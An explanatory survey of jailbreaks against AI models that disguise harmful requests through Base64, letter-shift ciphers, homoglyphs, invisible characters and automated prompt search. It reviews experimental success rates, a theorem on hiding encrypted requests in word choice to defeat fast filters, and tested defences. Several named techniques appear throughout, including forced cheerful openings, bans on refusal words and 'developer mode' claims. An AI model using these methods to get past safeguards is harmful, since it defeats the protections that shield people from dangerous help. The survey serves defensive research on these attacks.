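# Jailbreaks that use obfuscated characters or machine-written prompts

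## Refusal training and the two kinds of jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Most well-known jailbreaks use plain language, such as asking the model to play a character with no rules or claiming to need the answer for research. Two other kinds look quite different. One hides the request in a code, a cipher or odd characters, so that the harmful words never appear in their usual spelling. The other is produced by a program or another AI model, which writes a prompt, checks how the target responds and tries again. The two kinds overlap, since a program can also write in cipher. Both require developers to prepare a model for inputs that nobody on the team would have thought to type.

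### How a model reads text

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, processes text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which range from a fragment of a character to a whole word, and gives each one a number. From these numbers, the model predicts the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

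Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and repeatedly merges the pair that appears most often in a large body of text. Common words become single tokens, while very rare strings are split into several. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) took 613 characters of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and shifted each letter three places along the alphabet. The number of characters stayed the same, but the number of tokens rose from 128 to 294 with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

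A disguised message therefore reaches the model as a long sequence of rare fragments, which large models can often still understand.

### Refusals and classifiers

Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model broad abilities, including some that developers don't want users to have access to. Refusal training comes afterwards. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe its usual two steps in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example prompts paired with ideal answers, and the ideal answer to a harmful prompt is a polite refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes the first model more likely to produce answers like those that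 scored well. The scoring model has usually been trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

Refusal training gives the model a tendency to refuse prompts that resemble the ones it saw refused, rather than a rule such as "never explain how to do X". The developer controls only indirectly which prompts the model treats as similar. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) find the result brittle and point out that refusal training sorts prompts into safe and unsafe by the intent that the wording implies. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two undisguised prompts that asked for the same information. It answered the neutral-sounding one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

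Their alternative, safe-completion training, moves the judgement from the request to the answer. During reinforcement learning one model scores each answer for helpfulness, *h*, another scores it for safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0 earns no reward, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives might get *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 and earn 0.6. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with an ambiguous purpose and about as safe on openly malicious ones. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, and its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra still reports progress in safely completing unsafe requests with fewer needless refusals. Scoring the answer ought to help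 against disguised requests, which hide what the user wants, but the training still covers only the prompts that the developer thought to include.

Refusals of this kind come from the model itself, whereas a safeguard classifier, or guard, is a separate model or detector that checks the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Anthropic describes the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model as AI systems that "accompany the model". OpenAI likewise combines trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse. A harmful request therefore has to get past more than one check, and these checks may differ in what text they can interpret. Zychlinski and Kainan note that a guard may have been trained on different data than the model it protects, in which case the model can sometimes understand a cipher that the guard cannot. Vassilev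 and colleagues also warn of the opposite problem, that a guard and its model may fail on the same inputs.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a prompt from the system's main user that is meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. Companies sometimes use a stricter definition. After a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what he presented as a jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not show one. According to the company, he had coaxed the model to continue despite its conversational refusals, which is a familiar weakness, whereas a true jailbreak would bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development. Most research uses the looser definition, in which getting past the refusals is enough, so a report that a model "has been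 jailbroken" may not mean that its core safeguards failed.

Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In prompt injection, the hostile text is in material that the model handles on someone's behalf, such as a web page, an email or the output of a software tool. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and gets the model to override its developer's wishes.

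The confusion has a technical cause. As David C explains, a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data, and predicts the next token from a single stream of text. The terms have also changed. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog post about an earlier edition of the NIST work, the programmer Simon Willison complained that the agency had wrongly classified jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks". The techniques overlap, since someone who plants text in a web page can use any trick that works in a chat window, including disguised text.

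### The phrasing attack

A phrasing attack is a jailbreak written in ordinary, readable language. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students in Rome each spend two hours trying to jailbreak a small Italian model. They sorted the resulting 1,364 conversations, together with the earlier literature, into seven families. Three of these are phrasing attacks almost by definition. The user can give the model a role or a fictional scene, claim special authority (the classic example is "developer mode"), or try to persuade it with flattery, urgency, a supposed expert endorsement or nagging. The students' conversations averaged about three adversarial prompts each, and many attacks combined techniques.

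Phrasing attacks are the baseline for judging disguised ones, because a disguise is only interesting if it does something that rewording does not. Phrasing attacks are not easy to stop. David C, writing about prompt injection, advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack, and the same is true of jailbreaks. Still, a member of staff can read a phrasing attack, understand its purpose, and write fifty more like it for the next round of training.

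The border between the two kinds of jailbreak is a little blurred. Both taxonomies group synonym-swapping with the ciphers, although a sentence with "pilfer" in place of "steal" is still readable. It makes more sense to treat an attack as one of phrasing if its characters still spell ordinary words in the ordinary way.

### Four disguises for "good morning"

An encoded prompt is a request with transformed characters. The common transformations are old and public, and most were not designed to keep text secret.

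Base64 is a standard way to write any computer data with 64 plain characters; email programs use it for attachments. It has no key, so anyone can reverse it. A letter-substitution cipher replaces each letter with another by a fixed rule, such as the three-place shift that Zychlinski and Kainan applied to King's speech. Look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, are letters from different alphabets that have the same shape but that computers store as different numbers. The Latin "o" is 111 and the Cyrillic "о" is 1086, but they look the same on most screens. Invisible characters have a number but no shape. The zero-width space, for instance, marks where a long word may break at the end of a line.

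| Disguise | Result | To a person | To a filter that searches for "good morning" | To a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Z29vZCBtb3JuaW5n | Gibberish | No match | Rare fragments, often decodable |
| Three-place letter shift | jrrg pruqlqj | Gibberish with word-like gaps | No match | Rare fragments, often decodable |
| Cyrillic "о" for Latin "o" | gооd mоrning | A normal greeting | No match | Unusual tokens among familiar ones |
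| Invisible characters between letters | good morning | A normal greeting | No match, unless it strips them first | A broken-up word with extra tokens |

The filter fails in every row because it compares character numbers, and the disguise has changed them. A human reviewer can see that Base64 and ciphers contain something to decode, but can't see this with look-alike or invisible characters. The attack works only if the model can undo the disguise, which depends on its tokenizer and on how much similar text was in its pre-training data.

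Other disguises work similarly. Vassilev and colleagues list Morse code, Pig Latin and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits and symbols (as in "g00d m0rn1ng"). They attribute the success of the whole group to mismatched generalization, in which the model can process inputs that its refusal training did not cover.

### Prompts written by machines

A machine-written prompt is one produced by a search program or a language model, whatever it looks like. Vassilev and colleagues describe two main methods. In the first, a program optimises the prompt by altering it piece by piece and keeping the changes that bring the target model closer to a chosen goal, such as an answer that opens with agreement. The results may be strings that no person would write. In the second, an attacker model proposes prompts, the target answers them, and a judge model rates the answers to guide the attacker's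 next proposals. This method requires no access to the target's inner workings and no human involvement. It tends to produce readable sentences, so many of its prompts are like phrasing attacks except that a machine wrote them. Developers use the same methods on their own systems to find weaknesses before others do, a practice called automated red teaming.

Both kinds of jailbreak have precedents in junk email. Senders misspelled the words that filters looked for and padded their messages with innocent ones. Around 2007, some put the text into pictures and added random noise to defeat software that reads text from images. At a conference on spam in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning filter could automatically find words that, when added to a message, would get it past another filter. Spam had to stay readable to the person who received it, which kept the disguises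 mild, whereas an encoded prompt only has to be readable to the model.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that someone or something judged successful. Many studies count by request and not by attempt, so that a request scores as a success if any attempt at it gets through. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this common version as

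$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of harmful requests in the test, *q<sub>i</sub>* is one of them, and *y<sub>it</sub>* is the model's answer to it on attempt *t*. *K<sub>i</sub>* is the number of attempts at that request. *J* is the judge, which returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 for a failure. The term in bold is 1 if at least one attempt succeeded. If at least one attempt succeeds for 20 of 50 requests, the rate is 40%.

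The researcher chooses how to judge whether a jailbreak worked and how many attempts to allow. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues remark that one could define failure as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", which would be precise but unrelated to safety. A request that succeeds on the ninetieth attempt counts the same as one that succeeds on the first.

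### Kinds of evidence

Success rates come mostly from controlled experiments in which researchers give a model the same requests in plain and disguised form. A well-matched comparison can show that the disguise caused a difference, but only for the models and requests tested. Theory can explain why refusal training should have gaps and why they might be hard to list in advance, but it cannot predict their size in any particular product. Tests of defences measure how many known attacks a defence stops and how much harmless use it blocks. Vassilev and colleagues caution that such evaluations may understate what people with more time, money or luck could find.

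Organised attacks, where a company or institute invites people to break a deployed system or a close copy of it, partly address that worry, because the attackers adapt and the organisers can record how much effort a break took. Reported cases from public use show that something happened outside a laboratory, but they rarely include a count of failed attempts, and often the only source for the details is the attacker or the company.

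## Theoretical arguments for why these attacks are hard to anticipate

The usual explanation for the gaps in refusal training comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes: competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

### Two causes

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text well, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims don't conflict for most prompts, but a jailbreak can make refusal a poor way to meet the first two. One attack tells the model to begin with a cheerful agreement. The model tends to follow that instruction because it is harmless by itself, and a refusal after such an opening would be very unusual in the text the model learned from. Another attack forbids the words that refusals normally contain. Popular role-play jailbreaks exploit the same conflict with a dense set of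 instructions about how to play the character.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, whose objective has roughly this form:

$$\text{reward} - \beta \cdot \text{drift} + \gamma \cdot \text{text prediction}$$

The reward comes from the scoring model. Drift measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this stage of training, and the last term measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. β and γ weight these two terms. The objective therefore penalises the model for moving away from its old behaviour, even while it learns to refuse. A larger model trained on the same objective has the same conflict.

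Mismatched generalization, the gap in coverage that encoded prompts exploit, arises because pre-training uses far more text than refusal training, and far more varied text. The internet contains plenty of Base64, so a large model learns to read it and even to follow instructions written in it, but the harmful requests used in refusal training probably don't include any.

Attacks that rely on phrasing mainly exploit the first cause, and disguised text mainly exploits the second. A machine-written prompt can exploit either, because the search program that writes it keeps whatever works.

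### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all from the spring of 2023 and now several generations old. They tried 30 jailbreak methods on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, which the companies had presumably trained against. The researchers read the answers themselves and sorted them into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate.

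| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Cheerful opening | 22% | 0% |
| The same, with "Hello!" as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal words | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 question and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 question only | 9% | 0% |
| Best single combination of methods | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

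The paired rows are the best evidence for competing objectives. An instruction to open with "Hello!" is as easy to follow as one to open with agreement, but it doesn't make a refusal awkward, and it worked much less often on GPT-4. Reversing the rules about refusal words removed the effect on both models.

A comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo supports the mismatched generalization argument. The Base64 attack succeeded on only 3% of requests to that model, and 91% of the answers were unclear, because the weaker model couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it, which made it more vulnerable. Still, the encoding alone had less effect than the 34% suggests. When only the question was in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 9% of requests and Claude with none. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model's decision to refuse depends partly on the words it has already written, which would also explain why the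 cheerful opening works. If so, both causes probably contributed to the Base64 result.

The paper's most quoted result is a success rate above 96%. It comes from a second set of 317 requests, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers did not look at until they had collected their data. At least one of the three strongest attacks worked on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. These rates are for an attacker who can try several methods on each request and keep the best result, so they are a poor measure of how well any one disguise works.

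The authors acknowledge that the evidence for the causes themselves is indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so nobody outside the companies could confirm that it contained no harmful requests in Base64.

Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms "should be as sophisticated as the underlying model", a principle they call safety-capability parity. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that parity "may be necessary". They reason that a filter which can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request in Base64, and that every new ability of the model adds inputs the filter must understand. They noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, and guessed that GPT-5 might. Parity need not mean equal size, though. A few lines of ordinary software decode Base64 perfectly, so a small filter can match a much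 larger model on that one skill if its developers thought to include a decoder.

### How many disguises there are

A simple count seems to show that nobody could think to include them all. A substitution cipher can use any rearrangement of the alphabet, and the number of ways to rearrange 26 letters is

$$26! = 26 \times 25 \times 24 \times \cdots \times 1 \approx 4 \times 10^{26}$$

A computer that tried a billion of these alphabets every second would need about 13 billion years to try them all. With look-alike characters, the number of possible spellings also grows quickly as the text gets longer. If each letter has four forms, the ordinary one and three look-alikes, the eight-letter word "birthday" has 4<sup>8</sup> = 65,536 spellings, and "happy birthday", with 13 letters, has about 67 million.

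This rules out one kind of defence, a list of every forbidden string. It is much weaker as an argument against defences in general.

Most of the 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> alphabets may be unreadable to the model, and so useless to attackers. ROT13 is among the most familiar, yet when Wei and colleagues used it, 62% of GPT-4's answers and 91% of Claude's were unclear, which is often a sign that a model has not understood the question. An arbitrary alphabet should be even harder to read. But models can read more of these alphabets as they improve, so this protection weakens over time.

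The other problem with the count is that one defence can cover a huge number of disguises if it recovers the meaning. A table that maps three look-alikes of each letter back to the ordinary form needs only 26 × 3 = 78 entries. It undoes all 65,536 spellings of "birthday", all 67 million of "happy birthday", and all those of any other phrase. Substitution ciphers have a similar weakness. They hide which letter is which but leave the patterns of the language intact, so codebreakers have solved them by counting letters since the ninth century. In theory, about 30 letters of enciphered English are enough to work out any substitution alphabet.

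The difficulty therefore depends on how many kinds of disguise a model can read and whether a defender knows them. There are far fewer kinds than individual disguises, but their number has no obvious limit. Wei and colleagues asked Claude and GPT-4 to invent a disguise they would understand. Claude chose Base64, which any developer might have expected, and GPT-4 chose leetspeak in Spanish. A developer could easily have listed leetspeak and Spanish separately without ever testing them together.

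Blocking anything that looks encoded, without trying to read it, would also block legitimate text, such as the Base64 that programmers use every day and Russian written in Cyrillic.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

The counting argument treats disguises as a fixed stock, whereas an automated attacker adapts to the defence, which raises a different difficulty.

Training a model against known phrasing attacks works. Wei and colleagues cite signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed, including some that often worked on GPT-4. But Claude also refused a harmless request when it was placed in one of these role-play prompts, and some other method succeeded on Claude for each of the 32 harmful requests.

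A rough calculation shows why fixing attacks one by one may achieve so little. Suppose that an attacker has *k* methods, that each works on a request with probability *p*, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If 28 methods each work 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one works is about 95%. Eliminating one method lowers it to 94%. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's advantage, because when one method fails on a request, others often fail too, and a good repair usually weakens several methods at once. But a search program can add new methods faster than a person can remove old ones, and when the developer blocks a prompt, the program uses that result to choose its next attempt.

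Wei and colleagues did not test such a program. They used the term "adaptive attack" for a tally, made afterwards, of whether any method on a fixed list had succeeded. They did use GPT-4 to automate parts of two attacks, and they predicted an arms race in which models would generate the prompts that defeat their own safeguards.

The argument from search has a partial answer. Human attackers also adapt, so the program's advantage is speed and cost rather than an ability they lack. The program needs feedback to make progress, and the developer controls much of that feedback. A service can limit the number of attempts, suspend accounts that send hundreds of suspicious prompts, and refuse without giving a reason. Automated red teaming before release also helps, although a search that finds no jailbreaks doesn't prove that none exist.

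### A theorem about fast filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every bad prompt.

In their setting, people send many different innocent prompts to a powerful model that nobody fully trusts. A filter reads each prompt first and passes or rejects it. The filter has to pass almost all the innocent prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything. Its developers may try out prompts on the model while training it, but in use the filter doesn't have full access to the model's inner workings and has much less computing time than the model. The authors consider this realistic because if a filter were as powerful as the model, people might as well use the filter instead, and they would then have to make sure that it was safe.

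The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner invented in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future. Such a puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve, and additional processors don't help. The maker picks two large prime numbers *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and chooses a starting number *r* and a number of steps *t*. The solution is

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

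where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Someone who knows only *n*, *r* and *t* has to square *r*, take the remainder, square the result, and so on, *t* times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so many computers working together would be hardly faster than one. The maker knows *p* and *q* and can take a shortcut, by first reducing the enormous exponent:

$$e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1), \qquad s = r^e \bmod n$$

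A toy version has *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *n* = 33, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver works through 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 1,024 by 20, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates that 2<sup>4</sup> is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of steps, the maker still finishes almost at once, but the solver takes much longer.

Cryptographers state the assumption behind this precisely. Someone receives a puzzle that hides one of two known solutions, chosen by the toss of a coin, and has much less time than *t* steps. The chance of naming the right solution is then at most

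$$\frac{1}{2} + \mu(\lambda)$$

where λ is a measure of the puzzle's size and μ a quantity that becomes negligible as λ grows. A solver in a hurry can do barely better than guess.

The argument of Ball and colleagues then goes as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request. With some extra processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
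2. The attacker hides these bits in innocent text. A program that writes text uses random numbers to choose among likely words, and here the bits take their place. If four greetings are equally likely, for instance, then 00 might give "Hello", 01 "Hi", 10 "Good morning" and 11 "Good evening". The bits look random, so the prompt looks like any other.
3. The model, which the authors designed for this purpose, works back from the words to the bits. It carries out the *t* squarings, obtains the key, decrypts the request and answers it.
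4. The filter has no time for *t* squarings. If it could nevertheless tell these prompts from innocent ones, it would also be a quick way to tell the puzzle from random bits, and the assumption says that there isn't one. As the filter has to pass innocent prompts, it passes these too.

This works only if the innocent prompts vary. If everyone always sent the same sentence, there would be no choice of words to hide anything in.

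### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows only that such a model and such prompts could exist. The model decodes secret messages from word choice and obeys them, behaviour that Ball and colleagues call "contrived and deliberately pathological". They defend the example by recalling that programmers regarded a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts as a theoretical curiosity until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars. That is a fair warning, although many theoretical curiosities never become practical problems.

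The theorem also explains less about ordinary disguises such as Base64 than one might expect. A laptop can decode Base64 in a fraction of a second, and so could any filter, so these attacks succeeded in 2023 because of what the safeguards had learned rather than a shortage of computing time. The theorem does show that a developer can't prove a fast prompt filter will be safe for every possible model. It doesn't cover a filter with as much time as the model, since that filter could solve the puzzle.

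Ball and colleagues also give stronger versions of the argument, in which even a filter that runs longer than the model fails, provided it can't break encryption. In one version, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and hiding a single prompt requires no unproven assumption. Because the model must be set up to cooperate with the attacker, this version describes a sabotaged model better than a jailbreak.

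Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced*, cite later work that reported the weakness in guards in production use.

### Does the cryptography still hold?

The main theorem guarantees its conclusion only if its assumption holds, and late 2026 has been an unsettling time for cryptography. The 1996 puzzle is safe only while it is hard to factor *n* into *p* and *q*, because anyone who can do so can take the maker's shortcut. RSA, a widely used encryption method, also depends on factoring being hard.

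*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the agents had found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, which have about 309 digits and are long out of date. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, but it still accepts RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes the agency's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. DeepMind's result means he can't be quite right about small keys, but his inference is reasonable for large ones.

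Others are less sure. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) says he thinks the advisory implies serious trouble for a different family of methods, 256-bit elliptic curves. He writes that RSA "might" be fine as a stopgap, and the emphasis on "might" is his. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, seems to count RSA among the systems at risk, since Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, quotes him saying "assume anything that uses RSA". On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the systems. Goldwasser's own view, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), is that on today's evidence the foundations are not crumbling. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

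Most of this matters less for the theorem than it would for a bank. A filter has to decide before the model answers, with less computation than the model uses, so it can't use an attack on RSA that takes months in a data centre. The puzzle's maker can also choose a larger *n*. A truly fast method of factoring would be a problem for the theorem, and so would a way to speed up the repeated squaring without factoring. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved such a speed-up impossible.

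If the 1996 puzzle were broken, others might replace it. Ball and colleagues mention recent puzzles built on a version of Learning With Errors, a problem about grids of points called lattices, which may also resist quantum computers. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers reviewed new results from Anthropic. They described a quantum attack on certain *structured* lattices, which would take far too many resources to carry out. They reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and some of the results strengthened the theory behind those. As of early December 2026, the assumption that time-lock puzzles exist still stands, but it is rather more doubtful than when Ball and colleagues wrote.

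### Looking at answers and inside the model

Even if the theorem's assumption holds, a defender can let the disguised request through and check the model's output. The attacker wants a useful answer, and if that answer is in plain language, the disguise on the request no longer matters.

Ball and colleagues have a second theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies only when the harm in an answer is hidden, so that nobody can recognise it by reading the answer in any reasonable amount of time. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. They agree that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a weapon are closer to this easy case, at least for an expert, so output filtering mostly works for the requests that worry developers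 most. Classifiers that read answers in context rely on this. Part of the problem returns if the model encodes its answer, because the filter then has to decode it.

Another defense is to paraphrase every prompt before the model receives it, which should scramble bits hidden in the choice of words. Ball and colleagues prove that this can also fail if the attacker hides the message with a technique that survives paraphrasing. They base the technique on watermarking, which marks AI-written text so that its origin can still be detected after editing. They concede that fully provable watermarking is beyond current methods, so this result is the most conditional of the three.

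The theorem applies least to a defender who looks inside the model. The filter fails because it lacks the computing resources to solve the puzzle, but the model does solve it, so the decrypted request is present somewhere in the model's computation. A monitor with access to that computation would not have to solve the puzzle again. Ball and colleagues make no claim against such monitors. They conclude that judgement has to be part of the system that does the reasoning, and that an external filter will not be enough.

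Even with access to a model's internals, a monitor must recognise the request among billions of numbers, and Ball and colleagues describe today's models as largely uninterpretable. Zhang and colleagues have made some progress, detecting harmful content inside two guards for a few simple disguises, though not for true ciphers. The model itself might also decode the request, understand it and refuse. The model in the theorem never refuses because it is constructed to obey. Whether a real model refuses depends on how far its refusal training generalises, which a theorem about filters can't determine.

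## Experiments with encoded and disguised text

Researchers have compared plain and disguised harmful requests since 2023, and the share of disguised requests that succeeded has ranged from almost none to most. Much of this variation comes from which models the researchers tested and what they counted as a harmful answer.

### The first cipher experiments

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, held conversations in cipher with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They used unsafe questions from 11 areas, such as crime, insults and privacy, in English and Chinese. When they asked the crime questions in plain English, neither model gave an unsafe answer. When they used a three-place letter shift, 73% of GPT-4's answers were unsafe, and when they used Morse code, 55% were. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't hold a sensible conversation in either. It could sometimes follow the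 numeric codes that computers use for letters. With those codes, 37% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 68% of GPT-4's.

The more capable model was therefore less safe, as mismatched generalization would predict. But models that could read disguised text did not always give unsafe answers. Anthropic's Claude 2 replied sensibly to 96% of the crime questions written in numeric codes, and none of its replies was unsafe.

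Each disguised question also came inside a longer prompt, with instructions and sample exchanges. When Yuan and colleagues tried a version of this prompt with no cipher, 71% of GPT-4's answers to the crime questions were unsafe, about as many as with the best cipher. Changing only the sample exchanges cut the rate of unsafe answers for numeric codes from 68% to 2%. The surrounding prompt clearly accounted for much of the effect, so the experiment can't show how much a cipher achieves alone. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes the same objection to such studies in general, and adds a test with harmless encoded prompts.

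### Seven open-weight models

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, November 2026) compared disguised text with several phrasing attacks on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Each model received 250 prompts, 50 from each of five families. Direct requests had no disguise or framing. Role-play prompts asked the model to play a character without rules, and hypothetical prompts presented the request as fiction or education. Override prompts claimed to cancel the model's safety instructions. The obfuscation family included leetspeak, Base64, ROT13, Pig Latin, separated letters and foreign languages.

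Two judges scored the answers. The main judge, Microsoft's language model Phi-4, sorted them into four classes. "Harmful" answers contained usable harmful content, and "partial" answers contained some harmful content with heavy caveats or missing detail. Both counted as successes. The other two classes were refusals and confused answers from models that had not understood the request. The second judge was a simple program that counted every answer as a success unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals.

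The main judge gave these success rates:

| Model | Direct | Role-play | Hypothetical | Override | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 62% | 94% | 36% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 2% | 82% | 6% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 6% | 66% | 8% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 14% | 56% | 4% | 56% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 6% | 32% | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 6% | 26% | 0% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 2% | 18% | 2% | 64% |
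| All seven | 7.7% | 14.0% | 53.4% | 8.0% | 62.3% |

Obfuscation had the highest overall success rate and varied the least across models, from 56% to 72%. Hypothetical framing varied much more, but it beat obfuscation on three models and tied with it on a fourth. An attacker with no knowledge of ciphers could have done nearly as well by claiming to be writing a story.

Most of the successes behind the 62.3% rate for obfuscated prompts were partial. The judge counted about 218 of the 350 answers as successes but rated only about 25, or 7.1% of the 350, as fully harmful. Obfuscation still had the highest rate of fully harmful answers. The whole study produced about 45 such answers, so the other four families together account for about 20 out of 1,400, or 1.4%. These numbers are small, though, and nearly half of the 45 came from Mistral-7B.

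Niloy and Rahaman call their headline figure provisional. They have not yet validated the main judge against human ratings, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. They gave the judge only the first 500 characters of each answer. After seeing the judge's results, they decided to count partial answers as successes. They ran each prompt only once.

The design has two other problems. Phi-4 was one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own answers. The paper also doesn't describe the five families as versions of the same fifty requests, so some of the difference between families may come from the content of the requests rather than their form.

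The second judge was less accurate. Its list of refusals used straight apostrophes, so it missed "I can't" when a model wrote it with a curly one. At least 80 of the 472 successes it counted were refusals of this kind. It also counted many confused answers as successes. By its count, Llama 3.1 8B was far more vulnerable than Llama 3 8B, at 40.8% against 16.8% over all families, but the main judge put them at 18.4% and 17.2%.

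### A small test of defences

The same study tried four cheap defences on two of the models, using ten obfuscated and ten role-play prompts. The figures are the success rates that remained:

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Block prompts that match a list of suspicious patterns | 35% | 25% |
| Remind the model to refuse harmful requests in any form | 10% | 5% |
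| Have the model paraphrase the prompt first | 60% | 5% |
| Block prompts with unusual characters or encodings | 50% | 45% |

The reminder did best on Mistral-7B and tied with paraphrasing on Llama. It is also the easiest to try, since it only adds text before the user's message. But Niloy and Rahaman did not measure how many harmless requests it made the models refuse, and an instruction to refuse harmful requests in any disguise could easily make a small model refuse ordinary ones too. The other three defences blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but ten prompts are too few to show much.

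Paraphrasing the prompts almost eliminated successful jailbreaks on Llama. On Mistral, it appeared to increase them slightly, from 10 to 12 out of 20 prompts, but that difference could easily be chance. The filter for unusual characters changed nothing, although half of the prompts were disguised.

All of these figures come from the faulty second judge. Across the main experiment, this judge misclassified 49 of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals as successes, so even the model's starting rate of 45% may be too high. The test gives a reason to try reminders on a larger scale, but the effect sizes are unreliable.

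### Disguises the model can't read

Small models can't decode some of these disguises. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) planned to test ROT13 and Base64 on three open-weight models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. None of the three could decode ROT13, so the researchers dropped it. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, couldn't decode Base64 either.

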